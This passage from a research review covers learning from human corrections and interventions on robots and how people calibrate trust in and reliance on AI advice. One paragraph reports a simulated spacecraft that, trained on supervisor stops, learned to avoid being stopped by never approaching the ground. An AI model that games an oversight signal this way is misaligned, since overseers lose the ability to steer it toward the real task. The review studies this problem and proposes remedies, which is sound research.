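In data the researchers had held back, a rule based on recent progress caught 61% of the steps on which people intervened, against 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But people intervened on only 17.5% of the steps it flagged, so stalling is far from a full explanation of why they step in. According to the study's protocol, participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If the researchers had told them to do this, the instructions partly produced the finding.

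People's corrections were often poor. According to the reference value function, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After a corrective action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to succeed as it would have after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for people's actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success.

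These figures may understate people's skill. The participants steered with a desktop controller that restricted their movements. Some may have been following a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. The value function also rewards only quick success, so it would count a slower, gentler movement as a mistake.

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and estimates the future reward that each will bring. It keeps two estimates:

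task estimate = reward + γ × next task estimate

optimistic estimate = reward + bonus + γ × next task estimate

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus applies only to steps when the person was in control. The robot learns to choose actions with a high optimistic estimate and weakly imitates the person's actions.

With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the steps before the takeover. If γ were 0.99 and the bonus 0.5, the action just before the takeover would gain 0.495, and the action ten steps before it would gain 0.45. The robot would learn to get stuck because that leads to a takeover, which earns the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this by computing the optimistic estimate from the next *task* estimate, which never contains the bonus. When the researchers removed this separation in simulation, success fell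 as they raised the bonus. The bonus also loses influence as the robot improves and takeovers become rarer.

On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained controller for a two-armed robot. After this training, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 trials, but it never completed the full task with the best competing method. It poured coffee beans successfully in seven trials out of ten instead of three. Only one person supervised the training with the real single arm, so those gains may partly depend on how that person helped.

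The study also shows how a wrong assumption about when people step in can mislead algorithm designers. The researchers ranked six algorithms by how well each did when supervised by four real people. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking, but one that reacted to bad actions produced a ranking that favoured HG-DAgger.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

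The moment of a takeover can be informative even if it doesn't coincide with an error. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, drew on 3,585 corrections by 120 people who had watched a robot arm insert blocks into coloured holes. The researchers had made the arm aim slightly off or at the wrong hole in some trials. They then tried to infer which hole a person had in mind from when she stepped in, from where she grabbed the arm and how she first pushed it, and from both together. In its simplest form, the combined inference is

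P(goal | time, push) ∝ P(time | goal) × P(push | goal)

The version they tested gave timing more weight than the push.

The timing of a correction improved the inference when the correction had just begun, which could let a robot start helping before the person has finished. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the right hole. It made the early inference worse when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, when the person's hand was already near the goal. An early takeover also doesn't necessarily mean that the robot made a serious error. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

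Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, took the 876 corrections in these data that came within the first 90% of the planned movement and turned each one into a series of comparisons. They assumed that the person liked each position of the arm slightly less than the one before until the takeover, and that afterwards she preferred her own path, point by point, to the path the robot had planned. The comparisons from before the takeover were best for predicting when people would step in, with an average error of about a second, and those from after it worked well for identifying the goal.

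This approach requires a correction only to be better than what it replaced, not optimal. Data from Q-OIL suggest that corrections to single actions can fail to meet even this requirement, though a whole path to the right hole is probably easier to correct. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used what they learned from the comparisons to train a robot.

Timing also affects what a correction contains. Someone who steps in after an error has to undo it first, so her correction mixes recovery moves with the task, and a robot that copies her may make recovery moves when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that showed the robot's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds, so she could step in before the error. They then trained the robot to prefer her action to the one it had planned from the same position.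 With one type of controller, the success rate averaged 70.3% across four tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger trained on late corrections.

This gain depended on preference training as well as early correction. When the robot only copied the operator, early corrections beat late ones on two tasks, did worse on one and made no difference on the other. With preference training, early corrections did better on all four. In towel folding, for example, the robot succeeded in 68% of trials after early corrections and 36% after late ones, though each figure comes from only 25 trials. Early corrections also cut needless recovery moves about tenfold.

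DAgger works because it teaches a learner how to recover, but recoveries can also do harm, and their proportion seems to matter. Copying worked best on all four tasks with a mixture of early and late corrections. The same mixture reduced the preference-trained robot's success to 20% or less on every task, and Jiang and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Learning from brain signals

An error-related potential is a change in the brain's electrical activity when a person sees a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can record it, and unlike marks, corrections and takeovers, it takes no effort from the person.

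Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal as a reward. A neural network estimates *p*, the probability that the observer has just seen an error, and the robot's reward includes 1 − *p* as well as the usual reward for finishing the task and penalty for collisions. The network was right 70–90% of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings the researchers used, but barely better than chance for some. Late in training, a simulated arm that had to carry a can past obstacles succeeded in 39% of trials, compared with none without the brain signal and 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward.

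Even 80% accuracy produces many false alarms when errors are rare. If the robot errs on 5% of its moves and the network classifies 80% of both good and bad moves correctly, only about one alarm in six marks a real error. The robot can still learn from the average over many moves, but how well it learns depends heavily on the weight given to the brain signal.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a robot doing a similar task succeeded 22% of the time without the brain signal, 37% with the signal weighted at 0.3 and 14% with it weighted at 0.5. At 0.5 the robot also had the fewest collisions, and the researchers suggest that it had become too cautious to finish the task. These averages are only a rough guide because results varied so much between trials. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned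 Robot Control*, a thesis on the can-carrying experiment, Kim (2025) found that the highest weight tried, 0.7, worked best. The two experiments computed the reward differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable, but a designer would have to find a suitable weight for each new system.

A more basic limitation is that both experiments used recordings. The 12 people had watched a real robot in an earlier study, and the researchers replayed their brain activity while the simulated arm was learning. Nobody was reacting to what the simulated arm did, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a live observer.

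### What a correction leaves open

A correction often doesn't show which feature of the machine's behaviour was wrong. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and its owner pushes the arm down and away from her laptop in one movement. The robot scores each path as *w*₁ × (distance from the laptop) − *w*₂ × (height above the table), and must learn the two weights. If her push adds 10 cm to the distance and takes 10 cm off the height, it shows only that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is positive. She may care about the laptop, the height or both. It would help if she made a second correction that changed only the height, or if the robot asked about one feature at a time, as Merker and colleagues had theirs do.

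She may also care about something the robot doesn't represent, such as the noise of its motors, and then any conclusion about laptops or height would be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Bobu and others that guards against this by giving less weight to corrections that the robot's current hypotheses explain poorly.

The parts a person leaves uncorrected are also ambiguous. In the translation study, training treated every unmarked word as correct, but annotators had no way to mark a missing word, such as the English "ordinarily", which one German translation left out. Annotators who rewrote sentences also missed errors. They left in "Caboano", the machine's garbled name for a program called cadnano, and the system then learned from it as though it were correct.

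Whether a lack of correction means approval depends partly on the job people have agreed to do. With some of the image tools in Sporring's review, the user marks a few mistakes and the status of everything else is unknown. With others, she corrects and completes all the outlines in an image before moving on, so it is more reasonable to treat the parts she left alone as correct. Jiang and colleagues also built a rule for inferring approval into their headset system. While the operator kept control, the system counted the robot's proposed movements as rejected, and when she let go, it counted the latest one as accepted. The rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance if she keeps control a moment longer than she needs to.

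A supervisor's silence is weaker evidence than a correction, because she may have stopped paying attention or be waiting to see what happens. Many of the people watching the block-inserting robot waited until the end of its movement to take over. A robot that treated everything before a takeover as approved would learn that heading for the wrong hole was acceptable.

Even if the supervisor is attentive, a robot may not be able to infer the task from her silence. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. It can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and when they trained it with RLIF, it learned to stay away from the ground. They measure how informative a supervisor's stops are by the largest difference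 in task performance among the behaviours that keep stops to a minimum. If she stops every action that isn't the best one, the difference is zero, and the robot can safely treat silence as approval. If she stops only one bad action in one situation, almost any behaviour will avoid being stopped.

Their solution is to penalise both stops and departures from what the robot had learned before, for example from demonstrations. The spacecraft then keeps trying to land, because it started with some idea of how to do so, and the stops teach it to slow down. This works only if the earlier training contained useful information about the task, since stops of this kind can't teach the robot its goal.

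## When trust in a machine is calibrated

A machine that learns from a person has to infer what she wants, while she has to judge how far to trust it, often without finding out whether its output was right. Even if she knows its overall accuracy exactly, she can make worse decisions than someone who accepts everything it produces.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well a person's trust in a machine matches its capabilities. Calibration is the correspondence between her trust and what the machine can do. She overtrusts the machine if her trust exceeds its capabilities, and distrusts it if her trust falls short. Resolution is how precisely her trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to her trust. Specificity has two forms. Her trust has high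 functional specificity if it is tied to particular functions of the machine, and high temporal specificity if it changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment.

Suppose a program that transcribes meetings gets 95% of the words right in a quiet room and 65% in a noisy one, and a secretary has equal amounts of recordings from each. If she expects 80% everywhere, her trust is right on average but has no resolution, so she will waste time checking the quiet recordings and let errors through in the noisy ones. A colleague who expects 75% and 45% is right about the difference between the rooms but trusts the program too little in both. Trust also needs functional specificity if the program transcribes words well but often attributes them to the wrong speaker, and temporal specificity if someone turns on a fan halfway through a meeting.

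Low trust doesn't guarantee careful monitoring. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with a weak tendency detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more research.

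### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who knows this accepts 80 of its answers and reverses the other 20. If she chooses at random, about 64 of the answers she accepts are right, and her reversals correct about 4 more, so she ends with about 68 right answers. She would have 80 if she accepted every answer, and 100 if she accepted all the right ones and reversed the wrong ones.

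More generally, if *k* of the 80 answers she accepts are right, she ends with 2*k* − 60 right answers. She does better than she would by accepting every answer only if *k* is more than 70.

The random chooser's belief may be perfectly calibrated. If nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, she should be 80% confident in each. Her mistake is to accept only 80% of the answers because she is 80% confident in each. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if all of a machine's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the machine. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic.

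### Counting good and bad reliance

The simplest way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. But when a person already agrees with the machine, her final answer doesn't show whether she can judge its advice.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They count only the cases where the two disagreed at first:

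relative AI reliance = own errors fixed by following right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Imagine a moderator who judges whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with advice from a program.

| First answer and advice | Reviews | What she does next |
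|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | Keeps her answer |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer |
| She is wrong, program is right | 20 | Switches in 12 |
| She is right, program is wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. She looks worse on the simple count, because her final answer matched the program's on 11 of the 18 reviews it got wrong. But she had already made the same mistake on eight of those, and she switched from a correct answer to the program's wrong one on only three.

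Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who never changes her mind scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance. Someone who switches at random in 40% of disagreements scores 60% on self-reliance and 40% on AI reliance. The two ratios add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random, however often, so only a higher total, such as the moderator's 130%, suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad.

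This check changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge 16 hotel reviews with a program's advice, and showed half of them highlights of the words that had influenced the program. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference that was only just significant. Relative self-reliance barely changed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. They took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But without highlights the two measures add up to only about 101%, so people switched to wrong advice (28.1% of the time) almost as often as to right advice (29.6%). They seem mostly to have stuck with their first answer. With highlights the sum was 108%, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

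People's overall score for appropriate reliance can also rise without them getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that they improved this ability. If most of the advice is right, people can raise their score just by accepting more of it.

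Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for "appropriate" reliance. The person and the machine together must do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. The moderator would have got 72 reviews right by herself, and the program got 82. With its advice she got 81, nine more than she would have alone but one fewer than the program. To beat the program, she would have to resist its wrong advice more often than she refuses its right advice. Here she resisted wrong advice seven times and refused right advice eight times. The participants in the experiment also fell short of the standard, since their accuracy with advice was not significantly different from their accuracy without it.

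### Relying too little or on the wrong cases

The moderator might fall short because she follows the program too rarely or on the wrong reviews. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two losses. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the machine. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each side is to be right, given everything visible in the case, but doesn't know the outcome.

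Suppose the program is good at long reviews and bad at short ones. It is right in 18 of the 20 disagreements over long reviews and in 2 of the 10 over short ones. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The baseline is the better of always following the program and always following oneself. Here it is 82 right answers, from always following the program.
2. The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve. She follows the program on long reviews and herself on short ones, and gets 88 right. Her reliance level is 20/30, or 67%.
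3. The moderator followed the program in only 15 of the 30 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker with the same limit would use all 15 on long reviews and expect to get 84 right.
4. The moderator actually got 81 right.

She lost four right answers (88 − 84) by following the program too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She lost another three (84 − 81) by following it on the wrong reviews, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 6, to compare different experiments.

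The two losses need different remedies. Learning the program's overall accuracy might persuade the moderator to follow it more often, while learning that it struggles with short reviews would help her decide when to follow it. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

Their method also resolves a contradiction. By the simple count, the moderator seems to rely on the program too much, because she accepted 11 of 18 pieces of wrong advice and rejected only 8 of 82 pieces of right advice. Yet her reliance level is below the ideal. Guo and colleagues argue that the same contradiction often arises in studies of people who do worse than the machine alone. These people must be following the machine too little, but by the simple count, most of their errors come from accepting bad advice.

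Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a program about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the program too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the program less would therefore probably have helped little.

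The size of that discrimination loss is less certain. When every question is different, the data don't show how often the program is right on any one kind of question. The main estimate in effect let the ideal decision-maker see the right answers, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

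### Hard cases for the definitions

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that reliance is appropriate when a person follows the machine in cases where she should expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the machine 99.999%, she should follow it when she is unsure, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. To show the problem with judging reliance by outcomes instead, they imagine two identical loan applications on which a program gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the bank was right to follow the advice once and wrong to follow it once, though it could not have known which borrower would default.

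This proposal depends on which information counts. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. A beginner who knows only that the automatic setting usually works has good reason to leave it on, though we can still ask whether she should have read the manual. Measures based on outcomes remain useful for comparing groups over many cases, where luck tends to average out. But even an ideal decision-maker wouldn't score 100% on them, and in the moderator's example would still get 4 of the 30 disagreements wrong.

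Perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people who classify images, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. Both get help from a machine that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They rely on it equally well, yet the first reaches 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second 55%.

A different problem arises when the machine is more likely than the person to be right in every case. The person should then accept all of the machine's advice, but can never do better than the machine, so no behaviour would meet Schemmer and colleagues' standard. Guo and colleagues' definition sensibly sets the appropriate reliance level at 100%. They found something close to this in data from Lai and Tan, who had also used fake hotel reviews. The program was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained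 little from considering the participants' judgments as well. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a better judge, but it shows little about whether they can spot that judge's mistakes.

Some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a forager knows that an app is right 95% of the time when it identifies a mushroom as edible. If a good meal is worth 1 to her and a poisoning is worth −100, eating the mushroom has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or about −4. She should leave every mushroom the app recommends, even though her trust in it is high and perfectly calibrated. If we counted each correct recommendation she rejected as under-reliance, we would record it 95 times in 100. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring losses in payoffs instead of counting errors.

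Whether a machine helps can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that doctors working alone miss 20 tumours and order 50 needless biopsies, and that with a program they miss 15 and order 80. The program is worth having only if a missed tumour is more than six times as bad as a needless biopsy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) offers a statistical test that shows, for each relative weight given to the two errors, whether the data support working with the machine, support working without it, or are inconclusive.

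*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct choice, so researchers cannot calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Lee and See's definition of trust still applies to some extent, because it concerns whether the machine will help someone achieve their goals. A woman deciding whether to move abroad for a job can check whether a chatbot considered what she cares about, and whether it gives the same advice when she rewords the question. If it recommends opposite choices on the same facts, she has little reason to defer to it, whatever the right choice is. Consistent advice could still be bad, so these checks can more easily lower her trust than justify it.

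### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw highlights followed correct advice more often than those who didn't, but the two groups' answers were about the same, averaging 4.40 on a seven-point scale with highlights and 4.45 without.

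How much people say they rely on a machine is only loosely related to how they behave. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance on an AI system explained 18% of the variation in how often people followed its advice, close to the fifth that trust explained in the ship experiment. Stated reliance explained only 7% of the variation in how often they used the system's explanations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

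Stated trust and behaviour can also diverge after a failure. In the dataset *The Transparency Paradox* (2026), people estimated ages over four rounds. Each time, they saw a program's estimate and could then revise their own. The measure of behaviour is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the program's estimate that a person moves. Someone who first says 30, sees the program's 40 and settles on 34 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The program's estimate in the second round was deliberately wrong. According to the dataset's description, stated trust could stay high even as the weight of advice fell in the third and fourth rounds. But people answered the trust questionnaire only after the error, so their answers can't show whether stated trust had fallen as well.

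One reason for such gaps is that a general questionnaire measures trust in the system as a whole, while people accept or reject advice one case at a time. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate their trust in a program's assessments of 15 skin lesions. There were five sets of lesions, and the program did better on some than on others. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% in scores on a general trust questionnaire afterwards.

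Ratings of single cases also have limits. In Ventura and colleagues' study, participants rated how much they trusted each assessment, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The three ratings were so highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished between them. Participants also made no decisions with the advice, so the study didn't measure how much they relied on it. It found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants weren't told the correct diagnoses.

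Asking people whether their trust in a system is calibrated doesn't show whether it is, because someone who overtrusts a system may well believe that her trust is justified. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they used. Those who thought their trust matched the system's performance also said they relied on it more. Rehman says this can't establish actual calibration, because the survey did not measure how well the systems performed.

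Behaviour is better evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show why someone acted as they did, as the case of the hurried pharmacist showed. A person may also accept advice because she had already reached the same answer. Recording her answer before she sees the advice rules this out, but it may change what she does. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who made a prediction before seeing the advice came closer to the ideal level of reliance than people who saw it from the start, though they were slightly worse at telling which advice to follow. Most of the behavioural evidence also comes from novices, who were used in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

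Questionnaires are therefore most useful for finding out what people believe about a machine and why they might refuse it, and records of behaviour are most useful for finding out what they did and what they lost by it. To test calibration, researchers can ask people in each case how likely the machine is to be right and compare the answers with its record, much as they would test the machine's own confidence estimates. When people say 90%, the machine should be right about nine times in ten. The forager who leaves the mushroom would say 95%, which would show that she refused the app's advice because of the stakes, not because she distrusted it.

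## How people learn where a machine fails

To decide which of a machine's answers to check, a person needs to know its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Knowing its overall accuracy isn't enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that indicates, for each input, whether the machine's output is correct. This is different from the decision boundary, which in a spam filter separates the messages it blocks from those it lets through. The filter's error boundary separates the messages it sorts correctly from those it doesn't.

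Few machines come with a description of their error boundary, so people mostly learn it from experience. To do so, they must find out that an output was wrong while they still remember the case. They must also see enough errors to notice what the errors have in common, and the errors must follow a pattern they can recognise. Suppose a birdwatcher has an app that identifies birds by their song but makes mistakes with starlings, which mimic other species. She could learn this on morning walks if she often sees the bird soon after the app names it, but she would learn much less at night, when birds are hard to see.

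### Why simple and consistent boundaries are easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues tested how the pattern of a machine's errors affects learning. Online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a "compute" button, which gave the right label but earned nothing. The researchers chose at random which kinds of object were defective, so workers couldn't judge for themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Workers saw the result after every choice.

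In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and stopped accepting advice about them, but she kept accepting it about small blue circles. After more losses, she learned to override Marvin on those too. She made one more mistake on a small red circle before settling on the rule that covered both colors.

She needed several errors because each one fits many rules. The objects in this version had three visible features, so a failure on a small red circle could mean that Marvin was wrong about small objects, red objects, circles or any combination, which makes seven possible rules. With five features there would be 31. In the experiment, workers generally earned less when objects had more features and when the boundary took longer to state, for example when Marvin was wrong about red squares and small circles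 instead of red squares alone.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In three versions, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and that share stayed close to half.

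The payoffs may explain part of this last result. In the fourth version, a worker who accepted advice on an object outside the rule gained on average only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a worker who had learned the rule had little reason to accept it. The experiment may also overstate how well people learn, because the researchers dropped the quarter of workers with the lowest scores. They did this to exclude careless workers, but they may also have excluded people who tried and failed to learn. The sample was also small, with only 25 workers in each condition.

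A boundary can be consistent and still look random to the user. If the bird app fails whenever a recording contains a hiss too high for people to hear, the birdwatcher can't see the pattern. Bansal and colleagues note that this can happen whenever a machine uses information that people don't have. They suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate machine if its errors are easier to predict, because its users may then make better decisions.

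### When errors are rare and hard to predict

The best current language models make few errors on easy questions, and those errors follow no simple rule. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered correctly on a single try 96–98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

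If these models had a 3% chance of error on every answer, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors concentrate on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also reports repeatable errors. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models they had tested failed 461 of the 2,876 items in all three attempts.

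A repeatable error helps a user only if she can recognise the next case like it. Kelly and colleagues tested models on families of problems, each with four versions. When a family caused errors among the 12 best models, usually only one version did. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three. A user who saw that failure would reasonably, but usually wrongly, expect the model to struggle with the other versions.

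A user's own sense of what is difficult is also an unreliable guide to where a model will fail. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64, so the models tended to do worse where people did better. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks the models got wrong most often.

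Users can still learn some broad rules. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, so it makes sense to check what a model reports about a picture. But users who follow this rule will also check many correct answers, because the best models got most of the picture questions right.

When a machine rarely fails, people have trouble learning the details of where it fails. At an error rate of 3%, someone who asks 50 questions will get one or two wrong answers on average and has about a 22% chance of getting none. She may also miss the errors that do occur, since in roughly a third of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. These rates don't carry over directly to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and people also ask models about much harder things.

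### Learning what a machine's confidence means

If a machine reports how confident it is, a user can learn how its confidence relates to its accuracy and may not need to find a pattern in the questions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well 200 people could do this over 50 rounds. In each round, people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence from 0% to 100%. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the confidence score meant.

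The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers gave it one of four kinds of confidence. The table shows the typical confidence score for right and wrong answers, and how often people judged the AI correctly.

| Kind of confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
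| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model in which a person learns two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, sets how likely she thinks the AI is to be right when it reports 50% confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, sets how strongly her belief responds to the score. If *c* is the AI's confidence and *v* is the probability she gives to its being right, then

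log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*)

where log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value.

After each round she compares her expectation with what happened. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then updates both quantities:

new *b* = *b* + α<sub>b</sub> × δ

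new *w* = *w* + α<sub>w</sub> × δ × log-odds(*c*)

The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> set how much one surprise changes her expectation, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. Psychologists call this kind of update the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

On average, people started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose the overconfident AI reports 70% and is wrong:

1. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the log-odds of *v* are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.18. She thinks the AI is 77% likely to be right.
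2. It is wrong, so δ = 0 − 0.77 = −0.77.
3. After wrong answers from this AI, the average learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Her baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25, and her sensitivity to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66.
4. The next time the AI reports 70%, the log-odds are 0.25 + 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.81, so she thinks it is 69% likely to be right.

One error lowers her estimate by eight percentage points, but it is still too high, because this AI was right only about a quarter of the time when it reported 70%. By the last round, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to almost 3. At those values, a person expects the AI to be right only when its score is above roughly two-thirds, which is close to the best cut-off of about three-quarters.

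People learned at different rates from right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46 versus 0.29), while sensitivity changed faster after right ones (0.55 versus 0.05). The pattern reversed with the underconfident AI, where baseline trust changed faster after right answers (0.51 versus 0.14) and sensitivity changed faster after wrong ones (0.49 versus 0.04).

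Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes, such as a mistake by a highly confident AI. This doesn't quite fit their design, since the overconfident AI's wrong answers usually came with a score near 50%. The formula suggests another reading, because the log-odds are zero at 50%. An error at that score gives no evidence about sensitivity and can only be evidence about baseline trust.

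Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In this condition, 44% of people failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. By the end, the average sensitivity to the confidence score was 0.01 among those who failed and −2.15 among those who succeeded. Those who failed were ignoring the score, which was better than believing it, but they had not learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign.

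The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong in about 25 of 50 rounds, people got immediate feedback, and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The experiment shows that people can correct for a consistent distortion when they have plenty of evidence, but not that they would do so with a chatbot that is rarely wrong.

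### Learning without the right answers

Outside experiments, people often learn late or never whether a machine's answer was right, and those who asked because they didn't know the answer have trouble noticing a mistake themselves. Even when they know the outcome, it can be hard to tell whether the machine contributed to it. For example, a job application can fail for many reasons other than the chatbot's help with the letter.

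Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how much this missing feedback matters. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was always an AI assistant. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the person's answer. Only some people received the correct answer after each conversation.

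The table shows how often the assistant won people over in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment and question | Ground-truth feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people were unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: people were unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: people were sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
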